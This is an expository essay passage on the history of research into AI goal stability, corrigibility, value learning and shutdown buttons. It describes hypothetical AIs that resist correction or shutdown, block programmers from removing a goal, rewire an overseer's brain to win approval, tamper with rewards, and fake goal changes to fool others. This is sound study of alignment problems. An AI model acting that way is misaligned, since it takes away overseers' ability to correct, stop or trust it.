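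Both men wanted the AI to leave its goals alone until it understood what it was doing. Yudkowsky thought explaining the risks to the AI would keep it cautious. A mistake in rewriting its goals might cause an unlimited catastrophe, whereas one in its code might shut the system down.

Two days later, *Comparative AI disasters* (Yudkowsky, 1999) compared two imaginary machines. Bostrom's AI starts with the goal of maximizing joy, has no justification for it, and never checks for one. Yudkowsky's AI reaches a similar goal through the interim logic. Both have precautions, such as not harming humans, and at first they make nearly the same choices.

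Each machine then notices that goals are a crude way of storing decisions to avoid working them out every time, and it redesigns its goal system. Yudkowsky's AI can transfer its goal because the goal is a chain of reasoning that the new system can also represent. If it fails to do this before the switch, it shuts down. Bostrom's AI may decide that its unexplained goal was a quirk of the old system and drop it. It might then keep running and build new goals from knowledge that nobody had prepared for that purpose.

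Yudkowsky had realized only that day that his own architecture did not need a separate goal system, so the example involved a change he had not foreseen. He added that if either designer had done the job at all properly, the AI would have asked for advice first.

The thought experiment shows how a clumsy redesign could lose a goal, but not why Bostrom's AI would choose to lose it. On Omohundro's account, an AI with the goal of maximizing joy would reject a new system that left joy out. Yudkowsky's AI objects to unjustified goals because he designed it to check goals for justifications. A machine without that feature might keep an arbitrary goal indefinitely. In 1998, Yudkowsky had included superintelligences with arbitrary, perhaps human-programmed, goals among his possible futures, but he rated this outcome only "very slightly plausible".

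### Brown's tool with one goal

Billy Brown agreed with Yudkowsky that no group of humans could impose lasting constraints on a self-modifying system of such complexity, but drew the opposite conclusion, that it might be better not to build one. In December 1998 he suggested instead a powerful tool made from much the same parts. It would have a single arbitrary top-level goal and would stop running once it achieved that goal. It would lack full self-awareness. It could write and modify other programs, including better AIs, but could not recode itself while running.

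Yudkowsky (1998) replied on 7 December that the features Brown wanted to remove were too central to useful intelligence to leave out. A tool that solves hard problems has to break them into smaller ones, so it needs subgoals, and a fairly small blind search might then lead it to interim goals. The goal system that programmers wrote might also not be the one that governed its behavior. Self-awareness was just as hard to remove, because a system with two modules that can analyze each other is already examining itself.

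Yudkowsky's main example was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that learned which of its own rules of thumb worked best. He thought it came closest to the broad usefulness that Brown had in mind, but that it would "collapse in a heap" without its ability to watch and improve itself. He saw a trade-off between usefulness and predictability. EURISKO is reasonable evidence that some self-monitoring helps a program, but it does not show that a self-monitoring program will start to question its terminal goal.

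Yudkowsky was also willing to leave the terminal goal open partly out of fear. He told Brown that the main reason to build a seed AI was to get there before the nanotechnologists, whose inventions he expected to destroy the world within a few years. He also said he would trust an AI over any human, himself included. A year later, he wrote that people could not know what smarter minds would do, but that creating them was probably better than having only human minds until humanity blew itself up.

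*The Plan to Singularity* (2000) set a schedule for this. By 2010, or preferably 2005, the seed AI should reach the point where it "can decide what to do next". The plan defined success as the existence of at least one smarter-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe and "take the next step into the future". The new mind would decide what that step was.

### Why Yudkowsky gave the view up

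In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky (2008) traced his change of mind to a thought he had in 2000, that some people might prefer an AI to do particular things, such as not kill them, even if life is meaningless. He first answered that if life is meaningless, nothing is right, so respecting their preferences would not be right either.

He believed he had proved that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was, so nobody could have a justified conflict of interest over it. He did not stop at that answer because it threatened this conclusion, which he valued. People who wanted to live even in a meaningless world already had a reason to oppose his project and support one that would respect that wish. Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, was probably one of them. Fabulich had made much the same point in March 1999.

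Yudkowsky set out to devise a fallback morality in case superintelligences do not derive motives from pure logic. To do this, he had to think for the first time about how to specify a morality that programmers could put into a machine. He credited this work, more than his reasons for starting it, with gradually changing his mind. By September 2000 he favored a design with separate parts for objective and subjective morality, which fits this recollection.

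Yudkowsky was slow to admit the error. According to a LessWrong summary of the next day's essay, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, treating Friendly AI as a contingency plan gave him a line of retreat that let him reconsider his views. He published a design for benevolent goal systems in June 2001 and another in 2004.

By 2008 he had traced his mistake to equating a "universally compelling argument" with what is right. If an argument would persuade every sufficiently intelligent mind to act in a certain way, it would help us predict what superintelligences will do, but we would need further reasons to conclude that they ought to do it. In 1998 he had accepted that the ultimate good might involve rendering humanity down for its atoms. Many people would take that conclusion as evidence that the argument had gone wrong.

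There is also probably no argument that could move every mind. For any superintelligence that tries to maximize something, one can imagine another that is identical except for a component that makes it minimize that thing instead. The two could accept all the same facts and proofs and still do opposite things.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another of the 2008 essays, Yudkowsky wrote that he had taken "a mysterious view of morality". In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, which concerns the race against other technologies, he recalled having been more afraid that others would get there first than that he would make a fatal mistake himself. He later understood that even the best project available could kill everyone. He wrote these recollections years afterward, partly to warn other would-be AI builders, but the messages of 1998 and 1999 support their description of what he used to believe.

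### Wang's case that goals change with experience

Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, also expected an intelligent machine's goals to change, but he did not think it would discover the correct ones. He debated the question by letter in April 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*). Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system must therefore act before it has considered everything relevant, and its experience will keep changing both its beliefs and its goals.

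Wang (2012), in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, explained why the goals a system derives may end up inconsistent with the goals it was given. Designers and users give the system its input goals, and it uses its beliefs to derive further goals from them. Some of the goals are vague, and some conflict. The system cannot consult all of them for each decision or keep a complete record of how it derived them.

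A chess program could go wrong in this way. Suppose its input goal is to win, and it learns from experience that it usually wins when it keeps its queen. It derives the goal of protecting the queen, and later deletes its record of why it adopted that goal to save memory. It then keeps its queen even when sacrificing it would win the game. Protecting the queen now determines its moves, although it never decided to drop the goal of winning.

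Wang used this account against Yudkowsky's later claim that an AI might remain knowably stable in its goals through many self-modifications. He argued that only an axiomatic system with unlimited resources could know the consequences of its actions accurately enough for that. He did not think it was necessarily bad for goals to change, since human nature had grown out of animal nature and departed from it. He compared designing a safe AI to requiring parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. He thought safety would depend mainly on education, meaning control over the system's experience, especially early on, and that even this would not guarantee it.

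Muehlhauser agreed that an AI's instrumental goals would adapt to experience, but he concluded from Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity that an advanced AI would preserve its final goals. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to play through *Super Mario Bros.* within 30 minutes, he would be fairly confident that it would do so, even though nobody could predict its exact moves.

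This reply assumes that the machine can identify its final goals. Wang's machine may have lost the record of which goals are final, and a reason to protect them would not help it find them. Muehlhauser's argument is stronger for a machine with resources to spare, which could label its input goals permanently and check its derived goals against them from time to time. The chess program would need very little memory to store the instruction to win, but it would need a lot of time to check every rule it had ever learned against that instruction. Wang's argument applies to any rules it leaves unchecked.

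## The view that goals may be revised under a fixed standard

Wang's machine changes its goals without deciding to. After Yudkowsky gave up the idea that a seed AI should discover its own goals, he published two designs in which the AI would deliberately change its terminal goals whenever it found a mistake in them. It would judge each change by a fixed standard to distinguish corrections from corruptions.

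Yudkowsky presented the first design in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which compares goal systems by the mistakes they can recover from. An ordinary goal system can recover from mistakes in its subgoals, because it drops a subgoal once it learns that the subgoal does not serve the terminal goal. A seed AI can also recover from mistakes in its source code, because the code is another means to its terminal goal. Neither can recover from a mistake in the terminal goal itself, because it has nothing further to check that goal against. Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to recover from mistakes of this kind too, and even from mistakes in how its programmers had thought about goals.

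### Why an AI that is certain of its goals blocks corrections

Suppose an AI has three terminal goals, G1, G2 and G3, and its programmers try to remove G3. The AI judges the possible outcomes by the goals it has now. If it stops the programmers, its later self will pursue all three goals, so it expects to fulfill all three. If it lets them go ahead, its later self will pursue only G1 and G2, so it expects to fulfill only those two. It therefore blocks the change.

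Omohundro later used the same comparison to predict how self-improving systems would behave. Yudkowsky considered this comparison a fault that the design should prevent, because such an AI resists its programmers even when G3 is a mistake. He noted one exception in a footnote. An AI whose goal is growth might agree to change that goal if someone would otherwise destroy the AI, though cheating would serve it better if it could get away with it.

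The AI blocks the change because it regards its terminal goals as correct by definition. It can, however, accept changes to its subgoals. If it pursues a subgoal S1 only because it expects S1 to lead to G1, it has a reason not to drop S1 at random. But it also has a reason to adopt in advance the rule "drop S1 if evidence turns up against it", because it expects such evidence mainly when S1 does not lead to G1. Yudkowsky's remedy was to make terminal goals open to evidence in the same way.

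### Goals as hypotheses

He called the remedy external reference semantics. The AI treats the goals in its memory as hypotheses about something outside itself, which they may describe wrongly or incompletely. When a programmer corrects a goal, the AI takes the correction as evidence about that outside thing. Editing a goal doesn't change the thing it describes, just as an AI that edits its concept of the sky to make it green doesn't change the color of the sky.

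Yudkowsky distinguished three ways in which a self-aware AI might describe what it is trying to do. A chess program could put them like this:

- "I am trying to achieve whatever my goal slot contains." This program can succeed by putting something easier in the slot. Yudkowsky called this failure wireheading, after the idea of wiring a brain's pleasure center directly to a current.
- "I am trying to win games, as my code defines winning." This program has no reason to adopt an easier definition, but it will also fight off programmers who want to repair a faulty one. Yudkowsky called such an AI "too stable".
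- "I am trying to achieve what 'winning' refers to, and my code probably describes it well." This program can accept a repair. It still has no reason to adopt an easier definition, because that would not change what winning is.

He also worked out how strongly a programmer's remark should count. The AI starts out 90 percent sure that some action X is Friendly. It believes that if X is Friendly, its programmers will approve of it 80 percent of the time, say nothing nearly 20 percent of the time, and wrongly condemn it once in 10,000 cases. If X is unFriendly, they will condemn it 90 percent of the time, say nothing 9 percent of the time and wrongly approve 1 percent of the time. When the programmers condemn X, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

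P(X is unFriendly | condemned) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.0001) ≈ 99.9%

One remark from the programmers is enough to overturn the AI's opinion that X is Friendly. If they say nothing, its confidence in that opinion rises from 90 to about 95 percent, because they are more likely to speak up when something is wrong.

These figures change the result of the G3 example. Suppose the AI is certain of G1 and G2 but only 90 percent sure that G3 is correct. Each goal it fulfills counts as +1 if correct and −1 if mistaken. If the AI shuts the programmers out, it expects a score of 2 + 0.90 − 0.10 = 2.80. If it listens to them and drops G3 when they condemn it, it will fulfill a correct G3 in almost 90 percent of cases and a mistaken one in only 1 percent, so it expects about 2.89.

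| The AI's situation | Expected score if it blocks corrections | Expected score if it accepts them |
|---|---|---|
| It is certain of G3, and the programmers try to remove it | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| It is 90 percent sure of G3, and the programmers have not yet spoken | 2.80 | 2.89 |
| It was 90 percent sure of G3, and the programmers have now condemned it | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The middle row matters most for an AI that can rewrite itself, because the AI may have to decide whether to leave its goals open to correction before it knows what the programmers will say. Doubt about the goal usually does not affect how the AI ranks its plans, because it lowers every plan's chance of being Friendly by the same proportion. For example, if a plan has a 90 percent chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 percent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 percent chance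 of being Friendly. The ranking does change when one of the plans would stop the AI from learning more about its goals.

An AI of this kind accepts correction because of its estimates, however, and it may stop as those estimates change. If it came to believe that its programmers condemn correct goals more than 10 percent of the time, it would still think G3 more likely right than wrong after they condemned it, and would keep it. It would also keep G3 if it trusted them as much as before but started out 99.99 percent sure of G3, because a mistaken complaint would then be slightly more probable than a mistaken goal.

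Yudkowsky recognized that an AI might come to distrust its programmers. A young AI believes that its programmers know what Friendliness is because they told it so. If it finds an independent reason to doubt them, their assurances cannot remove the doubt, because untrustworthy programmers would say the same thing. For example, it might read about human nature and conclude that there is at least a 0.2 percent chance that its programmers are deluded about their own reliability. Its confidence in what they say could then normally not exceed 99.8 percent. He thought that this was tolerable but that a deliberate lie would be much worse, because an AI that caught its programmers lying about its goals would also have to doubt the methods they had taught it for detecting lies. He warned programmers not to exaggerate their certainty for the sake of safety. If they claimed 99 percent confidence and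 were right 95 percent of the time, the AI would learn to treat their 99 percent as 95 percent.

### When the correcting signal becomes the goal

Yudkowsky pointed out that a system with adjustable strengths for its goals does not become uncertain about them just because someone labels the strengths "probabilities". He warned that unless the designer is very careful, the goals will probably turn out to be stand-ins for whatever events adjust them. Those events would then be correct by definition, and the AI would try to bring them about.

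He illustrated the danger with four short dialogues. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI proposes to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The first AI is certain of its goal and refuses to change it, because a different goal would lead to fewer copies.

In the second dialogue, the designers have added a higher goal of making the programmer satisfied with the AI's goal system. This AI drops the copies as soon as he objects, but then decides to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction. When he protests, it replies that he will soon be completely satisfied with that idea too.

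The third AI treats the programmer's words as evidence of what he would want if he were thinking sanely. It accepts his correction but has already transformed the Midwest during the conversation. The fourth has also learned that it has been wrong about goals before, and that a ten-second delay does much less harm than a mistake on that scale, so it asks before acting.

The second and third AIs both change course when the programmer objects, so someone who watched only that part of the conversation might think them equally safe. But they would act differently if they could control his answers. An AI whose goal is his approval would achieve it by forcing him to approve, whereas an AI that uses his answers as evidence would learn nothing from a forced one.

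### How far the revision may go

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to learn what causes its programmers' moral judgments, so that it would not depend on their remarks forever. He called these causes "shapers". One example is the human tendency to demand a reason for treating one person differently from another. If a programmer calls something moral because of a sound principle and a factual error, the AI can keep the principle, correct the error and reach a better judgment than the programmer did. It would then overrule the programmer's statement using the programmer's own principles.

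The last part of the design, "causal validity semantics", applies the same treatment to the AI's whole architecture. Yudkowsky compared it to typing. An AI that sets out to type "friendly" and gets "frqendly" should delete the stray letter, unless it has reason to think the new word is better. It should likewise see itself as the product of human intentions that accidents may have distorted, including both bugs and bad ideas about how to build a goal system. If the programmers came to regret causal validity semantics itself, they could say so, and ideally the AI would rewrite itself without it.

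It is hard to say what remains fixed in such a machine, since the programmers may eventually replace even the method of correction. Yudkowsky's answer was a process he called renormalization, in which the AI uses its whole philosophy to judge each part. The AI might reject any single principle, but it would always have the others to judge by, and it could not use a principle to justify that same principle.

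He admitted that if someone deleted the AI's entire philosophy, the record of its programmers' decisions would not restore it. Restoring it would take an objective morality that could persuade even a mind with no preferences. Without one, he wrote, Friendliness is unstable in an ultimate sense. He hoped that an AI in this position would have no reason to do anything and would shut itself down in an orderly way, as its programmers had arranged beforehand. He called his conclusion that an AI built this way could handle any moral problem a human could "still very tentative".

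### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described the standard more definitely. He recalled that once he saw the problem, at age twenty, he first asked what would happen if the programmers did not get the AI's morality right on the first try. He therefore needed a procedure for correcting the AI's utility function that would stay stable while the AI modified itself.

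He called whatever a self-modifying goal system preserves through its changes an "abstract invariant". He thought maintaining one was relatively straightforward in theory, but designing one that would not wipe out humanity was hard, because even a perfectly stable invariant can be terrible. For example, if the invariant is a reward button that people press when the AI pleases them, the AI may end up filling the solar system with ever-larger numbers that represent its total reward. He also thought having no invariant was dangerous, and listed directed evolution, which maintains no constant target, among the easier ways to destroy the human species.

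The invariant Yudkowsky proposed rests on the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred will not simply hand him box A. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Fred will change his request when he learns where the diamond is, and the new request is a correction because he wanted the diamond all along.

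Coherent extrapolated volition applies this to humanity as a whole and to much harder questions. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. It would act where those predicted wishes agreed. If the wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, a young AI would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

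Yudkowsky called the procedure for working this out an initial dynamic and did not expect it to last. It would determine what procedure people would want in its place, or more generally what code humanity would want to run. This might be a better way of predicting wishes, a quite different kind of AI, or no AI at all. If people would not want their extrapolated wishes to govern anything, the system would replace itself or shut down.

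He rejected some attractive starting points because they would have closed off this option. One was to give every individual their own extrapolated wish. He objected that separate individual wishes could never change the rules for how they interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. A collective procedure could still give power to individuals later.

Almost everything may therefore change, including the AI's particular goals, its code and its way of predicting what people want. Each change must still be one that people would want, according to the procedure in force at the time. Even this requirement could be dropped if people's extrapolated wish were for a constitution that never mentioned extrapolated wishes. The procedure would then permit its own removal, just as a Gödel machine may delete its proof searcher when doing so scores higher under its utility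 function.

Yudkowsky thought the programmers would still have to choose where the process starts, because a procedure must exist before it can be improved by its own standard. He acknowledged that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different final versions, each best by its own criterion. He was prepared to accept any that led to a good place to live.

### Value learners and the trouble with correction

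According to LessWrong's *Value learning*, Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that designers should give an agent uncertainty over utility functions instead of a single one. The agent considers all possible utility functions and weights each by the probability that it is the right one. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, wrote the expected utility of an action a in such an agent as

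EU(a) = Σ P(w | e, a) × [ Σ P(u is correct | w) × u(w) ]

The outer sum runs over possible worlds w, and P(w | e, a) is the chance of world w given evidence e and action a. The inner sum runs over utility functions u. As the agent learns more about which world it is in, the weights change, and so does what it tries to achieve. Designers must supply the rule that connects worlds to correct utility functions, and that rule stays the same.

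Armstrong found that such an agent may try to control what it learns. His example, named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, is an agent that gives a 50 percent probability to cake being good and 50 percent to death being good instead. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask its programmers which is right. If it asks, it will do whatever they favor, which is worth 1 if they say cake and 3 if they say death, so the expected value of asking is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it should ask.

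But a small error in the formula reverses this. If the weights depend on the agent's evidence and action instead of on the world it ends up in, the agent scores the results of asking by its present, undecided values. A cake is then worth only half a point to it, even in a world where it has learned that cake is right. The expected value of asking falls to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, and the agent prefers not to ask. Like the AI with three certain goals, it judges its later self by its current values. Armstrong noted that Dewey's paper mixes the two versions of the formula.

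The correct formula leaves a subtler problem. Suppose the agent can predict that the programmers will say cake. If it asks them, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't, it will remain undecided, cause three deaths and score 1.5. By its own measure, it is better off not knowing. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would sacrifice something to hear the answer.

To prevent this, Armstrong required that no action should change the agent's average expectation about which utility function is correct:

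E[ P(u is correct | a) ] = P(u is correct)

Armstrong called this condition "conservation of expected ethics". An agent that expects to be told that cake is the right choice must already believe that it is. The condition has to hold given any other fact, because otherwise the agent would avoid news that mixes facts and values, such as "whichever is harder to make is the right one". Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that met the full condition, and he thought it might be too strong to be useful.

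In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) raised the more basic objection that uncertainty about the utility function does not make an agent corrigible, because the agent can still resist a correction to the rule by which it learns. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with outside correction, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and builds only successors that people can also correct.

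Suppose the programmers tell an agent to maximize the inner satisfaction of all humans and let it learn what satisfies them. They assume that if it does something alarming, they can express their dissatisfaction. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. It would use evidence to learn what satisfies people, but not to correct the programmers' mistake in telling it to maximize satisfaction. Yudkowsky, one of the four authors, had warned in 2001 that the signal that adjusts a goal can become the goal. In this example, the learning rule becomes the goal instead.

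The group then studied a simpler form of correction, a shutdown button. An agent that values its normal work more than shutting down has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, while one that values shutdown more has a reason to get it pressed. One way around this, which Armstrong had devised, is to make the agent indifferent. Let U_N be its utility function for normal work and U_S the one for shutting down. The agent's overall utility is then

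U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press], if somebody does

The two added terms make both cases equally valuable in expectation, so the agent will not give up any of its normal work to change the chance that the button is pressed. It also will not give up any to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues proved that whenever this agent rewrote its code or built a successor, it would abandon its shutdown behavior to avoid the slightest inconvenience. This is a serious flaw in a machine that improves mainly by rewriting itself.

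The agent would also take strange gambles. Suppose its utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The agent's expected utility rises to 10, although the coin is no more likely to land heads. In 2015, the group described the problem as wide open.

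### Does a machine that revises its goals choose them?

The philosopher Steve Petersen argued in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) that a machine with a complex terminal goal has to reason about that goal and cannot merely obey it. He considered the order to make as many paperclips as possible. The order leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips that are 20 nanometers long or so flimsy that they would snap at once. It also leaves open whether a paperclip counts if the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might clip it, into more paperclips. Programmers cannot answer every such question in advance, so the machine must learn what its final goal is, which in his view amounts to reasoning about it.

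An old objection to this, which he called Hume's dilemma after the philosopher David Hume, is that nobody ever learns a final goal. If a machine changes its final goal for a reason, the reason must come from some standard that the old goal failed to meet, and that standard was the real final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. On this view, the machines that Yudkowsky and Dewey described choose only means, because they did not choose the standard.

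Petersen replied that the line between ends and means is blurred when the end is vague. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value cheer over cash, we could say he has found a better way to get the happiness he always wanted, but that goal gives him little guidance until he decides what happiness consists of. Petersen proposed that people and machines settle such questions by looking for coherence among their goals, plans and beliefs. Coherence can rule out some goals, such as one that both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometers, but he thought it too formal to be a goal itself. He regarded Dewey's value learner as a coherence reasoner because it uses its beliefs to work out its goals and its goals to decide which beliefs are worth forming.

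Petersen hoped that this kind of reasoning would lead to ethics. He argued that software can copy and divide itself so easily that a machine would see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that shares its goals. He added that the machine should also count its designers as predecessors whose goals bear on its own. A machine built to make paperclips would then see that its designers wanted paperclips people could use, and by similar steps it would come to consider everyone's goals. He put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. He made an exception for goals simple enough to specify completely, such as maximizing the number of objects of a given alloy, shape and size.

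The backward step, from an agent to its makers, is the weakest. An agent has a reason to care about its successors' goals, because they will help to achieve or defeat its own. It has no such reason to adopt its makers' goals. Soares and colleagues pointed out that an agent that learns its programmers intended a different utility function still has an incentive to keep the one it has. Petersen's machine would consult its designers only if it already treated what they meant as relevant to what its goal is. External reference semantics is meant to build in that attitude, but coherence does not supply it. Petersen acknowledged the philosopher Allan Gibbard's argument that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be thoroughly coherent.

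Hume's dilemma correctly implies that the machine does not choose its standard, but knowing only that the standard is fixed is not enough to predict what the machine will do. Two machines could both keep the standard "do what people would want if they knew more" and end up with very different goals because they started with different definitions or learned different things.

Whether such a machine chooses its goals depends on how much its standard leaves open. If the standard allows only one answer, the machine discovers its goal rather than choosing it, just as Fred does not choose which box holds the diamond. But some questions may have no answer to discover, such as how strong a "good player" must be for Omohundro's chess robot if its programmers never considered the matter. If the programmers are available, the robot can ask them to choose. If they are not, and nothing else they wanted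 favors one cutoff over another, the robot has to pick one itself, and so chooses a small part of its own terminal goal.

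## When an agent that can rewrite itself has reason to keep its goals

A chess robot that has picked its own definition of a good player could later pick an easier one, such as one that counts wins against weaker players. Omohundro's argument implies that it would not, because those wins count for nothing under its current definition. The argument assumes that the robot scores its future by its current utility function and foresees how a new function would change its behavior. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out mathematically what happens when these assumptions fail.

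### Three ways of valuing the future

In their model, the agent acts at each step and the environment responds with an observation. Each action combines a move in the outside world with a choice of the utility function the agent will use from the next step on. The agent may choose the function it already has. A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies a score k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1, so nearer scores count for more.

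Everitt and colleagues deliberately overstated the agent's powers. It can make any change to itself at any step and knows what each change would do. If even this agent leaves its goal alone, an agent with fewer opportunities to change itself should too.

Let u be the agent's present utility function, and let v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on be the functions it will have adopted at this step and at later ones. Let h₀ be the history up to the end of this step, h₁ the history up to the end of the next, and so on. The three kinds of agent maximize different quantities:

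Hedonistic: E[ v₀(h₀) + γ × v₁(h₁) + γ² × v₂(h₂) + … | old behavior ]

Ignorant: E[ u(h₀) + γ × u(h₁) + γ² × u(h₂) + … | old behavior ]

Realistic: E[ u(h₀) + γ × u(h₁) + γ² × u(h₂) + … | new behavior ]

"Old behavior" means that the agent predicts its future as though it will keep choosing actions the way it does now, even if it modifies itself. "New behavior" means that it accounts for how the modification will affect its later choices. The hedonistic agent scores each moment by the goal it will have at that moment. The ignorant agent uses its present goal but overlooks how a new goal would change its actions. The realistic agent also uses its present goal, but takes that change into account.

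Everitt and colleagues illustrated the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent types a move and receives the game state and a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility is that reward. A bug in the interface also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent earns an average of 0.6 per step when it plays properly, for a discounted total of 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. If it uses the command, it still makes a good move at that step, but afterward it has no reason to prefer one move to another and earns only 0.1 per step.

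| Agent | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it switches to "always 1" | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent expects a perfect score forever, which has a value of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Everitt and colleagues proved that no policy has a higher value for such an agent than always choosing the function that returns 1. After the switch, the agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its scores, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone turned it off. Everitt and colleagues left open which conditions lead to which outcome.

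The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it may change its goal or damage itself by accident. Designers are likely to build such an agent if they assume its actions can affect only the outside world. A Mars rover of this kind might drive into a rock and wreck its computer, because it would expect to drive just as well afterwards.

For the realistic agent, the theorem requires three conditions:

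- The agent starts with a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal by the realistic formula.
- It expects the environment to respond only to its moves in the world, and not to changes it makes to itself.
- Its utility function gives no weight to such changes for their own sake.

Under these conditions, every policy the agent later adopts will choose actions that are as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen. To prove this, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would do worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation at least a small probability, so the new policy has a lower expected score than the old one, and the agent rejects it. The same reasoning then applies at the next step.

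The guarantee covers only situations that the agent can reach, so a later policy might contain terrible instructions for a situation that the agent's own actions will never produce. The theorem also allows harmless changes, such as rewriting the agent's code to run faster.

Everitt and colleagues admitted that the realistic agent's good performance is nearly a tautology, since the agent maximizes its expected score as measured by its original goal. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. Their theorem strengthens his result by showing that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes, even if the agent breaks ties at random.

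The theorem does not cover everything that could go wrong. A realistic chess agent will not reset its utility function, but it might tamper with the chess program to make it send high rewards. It will also resist its designers if they gave it the wrong goal. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned more about human values, it would have reason to turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning. It might also remove a habit of trying unfamiliar moves, because they usually lower the expected score.

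### When changing a goal serves the goal

The theorem's conditions exclude the exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom had already allowed. In his Memphis talk, Omohundro said the exceptions all arise because the agent stores its utility function somewhere in the physical world. The stored function can therefore matter to the agent for reasons other than its role in guiding the agent's actions.

An agent may have goals about its own goals, and these can give it reason to change them. Omohundro imagined an agent whose utility is the total time that its stored utility function equals zero. Its best strategy is to overwrite that function so that it always equals zero. He thought nobody would want to build such a system, but Bostrom gave a more familiar example, an agent that wants to become motivated by compassion. Similarly, someone who decides to have a child may not care much for children at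 the time, but may want to become a person who loves their child for its own sake.

Storing a goal also uses resources. Suppose the chess program's utility function includes long rules for scoring four-player chess, and that storing them slows its search enough to lose two games over its lifetime. If there is one chance in a thousand that it will ever need the rules, and not having them would then mean 500 fewer wins, deleting them loses 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 expected wins. That is less than the two games lost by keeping them, so the program should delete them. This exception matters less as memory gets cheaper, and it gives the agent a reason to drop only the parts of its goal that it hardly expects to use.

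Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguished changing a goal from ordinary learning in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. An agent might want one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When it proves the conjecture, it starts to act differently, but its goal covered both cases from the beginning. Its only reason to edit that goal is to save the space taken up by the half it no longer needs.

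They also mentioned that an agent may complete its goal or find that the goal makes no sense. For example, an AI that wanted as many souls as possible to reach heaven might conclude that there is no heaven. All its options would then be equally good by its old goal, including replacing that goal, so the AI would have no reason to protect the goal and no guidance about what should come next.

The remaining exceptions involve other agents. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with observing that an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show the result to its enemies. Revenge may leave the agent worse off, but an enemy who knows the agent wants it may decide not to attack. Bostrom described a similar change that helps with cooperation. An agent that makes keeping its word a final goal, and lets others verify this, can reach deals that would otherwise fail for lack of trust.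 Others may also simply prefer that an agent have certain goals, and it may gain by adopting those goals.

In all these social cases, the environment responds to what the agent has done to itself, which the theorem's second condition rules out.

### Blackmail and threats

Miller and colleagues listed three conditions that probably hold in most cases where an AI would want to change its utility function. The AI expects the change to produce better results as judged by its original function. It cares how other agents will treat it. Those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

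Blackmail shows how the conditions work together. Suppose an AI wants only to maximize the number of paperclips, and a blackmailer threatens to destroy 1,000 of them unless it hands over resources worth 300. The AI will give in because refusing would lose more paperclips, and any blackmailer who knows this has a reason to threaten it. The AI can change its utility function so that giving in to blackmail counts as a loss of 10,000 paperclips. If it shows the new function to potential blackmailers, they can see that it would refuse and that they have nothing to gain by threatening it. The change therefore saves 300 paperclips, as measured by the AI's original goal.

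Some blackmailers may not look at the new function, or may not believe what they see. If a share q of them still make the threat and carry it out when the AI refuses, the AI loses 1,000 × q paperclips on average, compared with 300 without the change, so the change is worthwhile only if q is below 30 percent. If nobody could observe the change, every blackmailer would go ahead, and the change would leave the AI worse off.

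Miller and colleagues pointed out that the AI would also have trouble defining blackmail. A negotiator who refuses to accept less than $80 of a shared $100 seems close to a blackmailer, but a barista who won't hand over a coffee without payment does not. An AI with a badly written clause about blackmail might refuse ordinary trades. It would usually serve its old goal even better if it could fool others into thinking it had changed, so its incentive to really change depends on how hard that is to fake.

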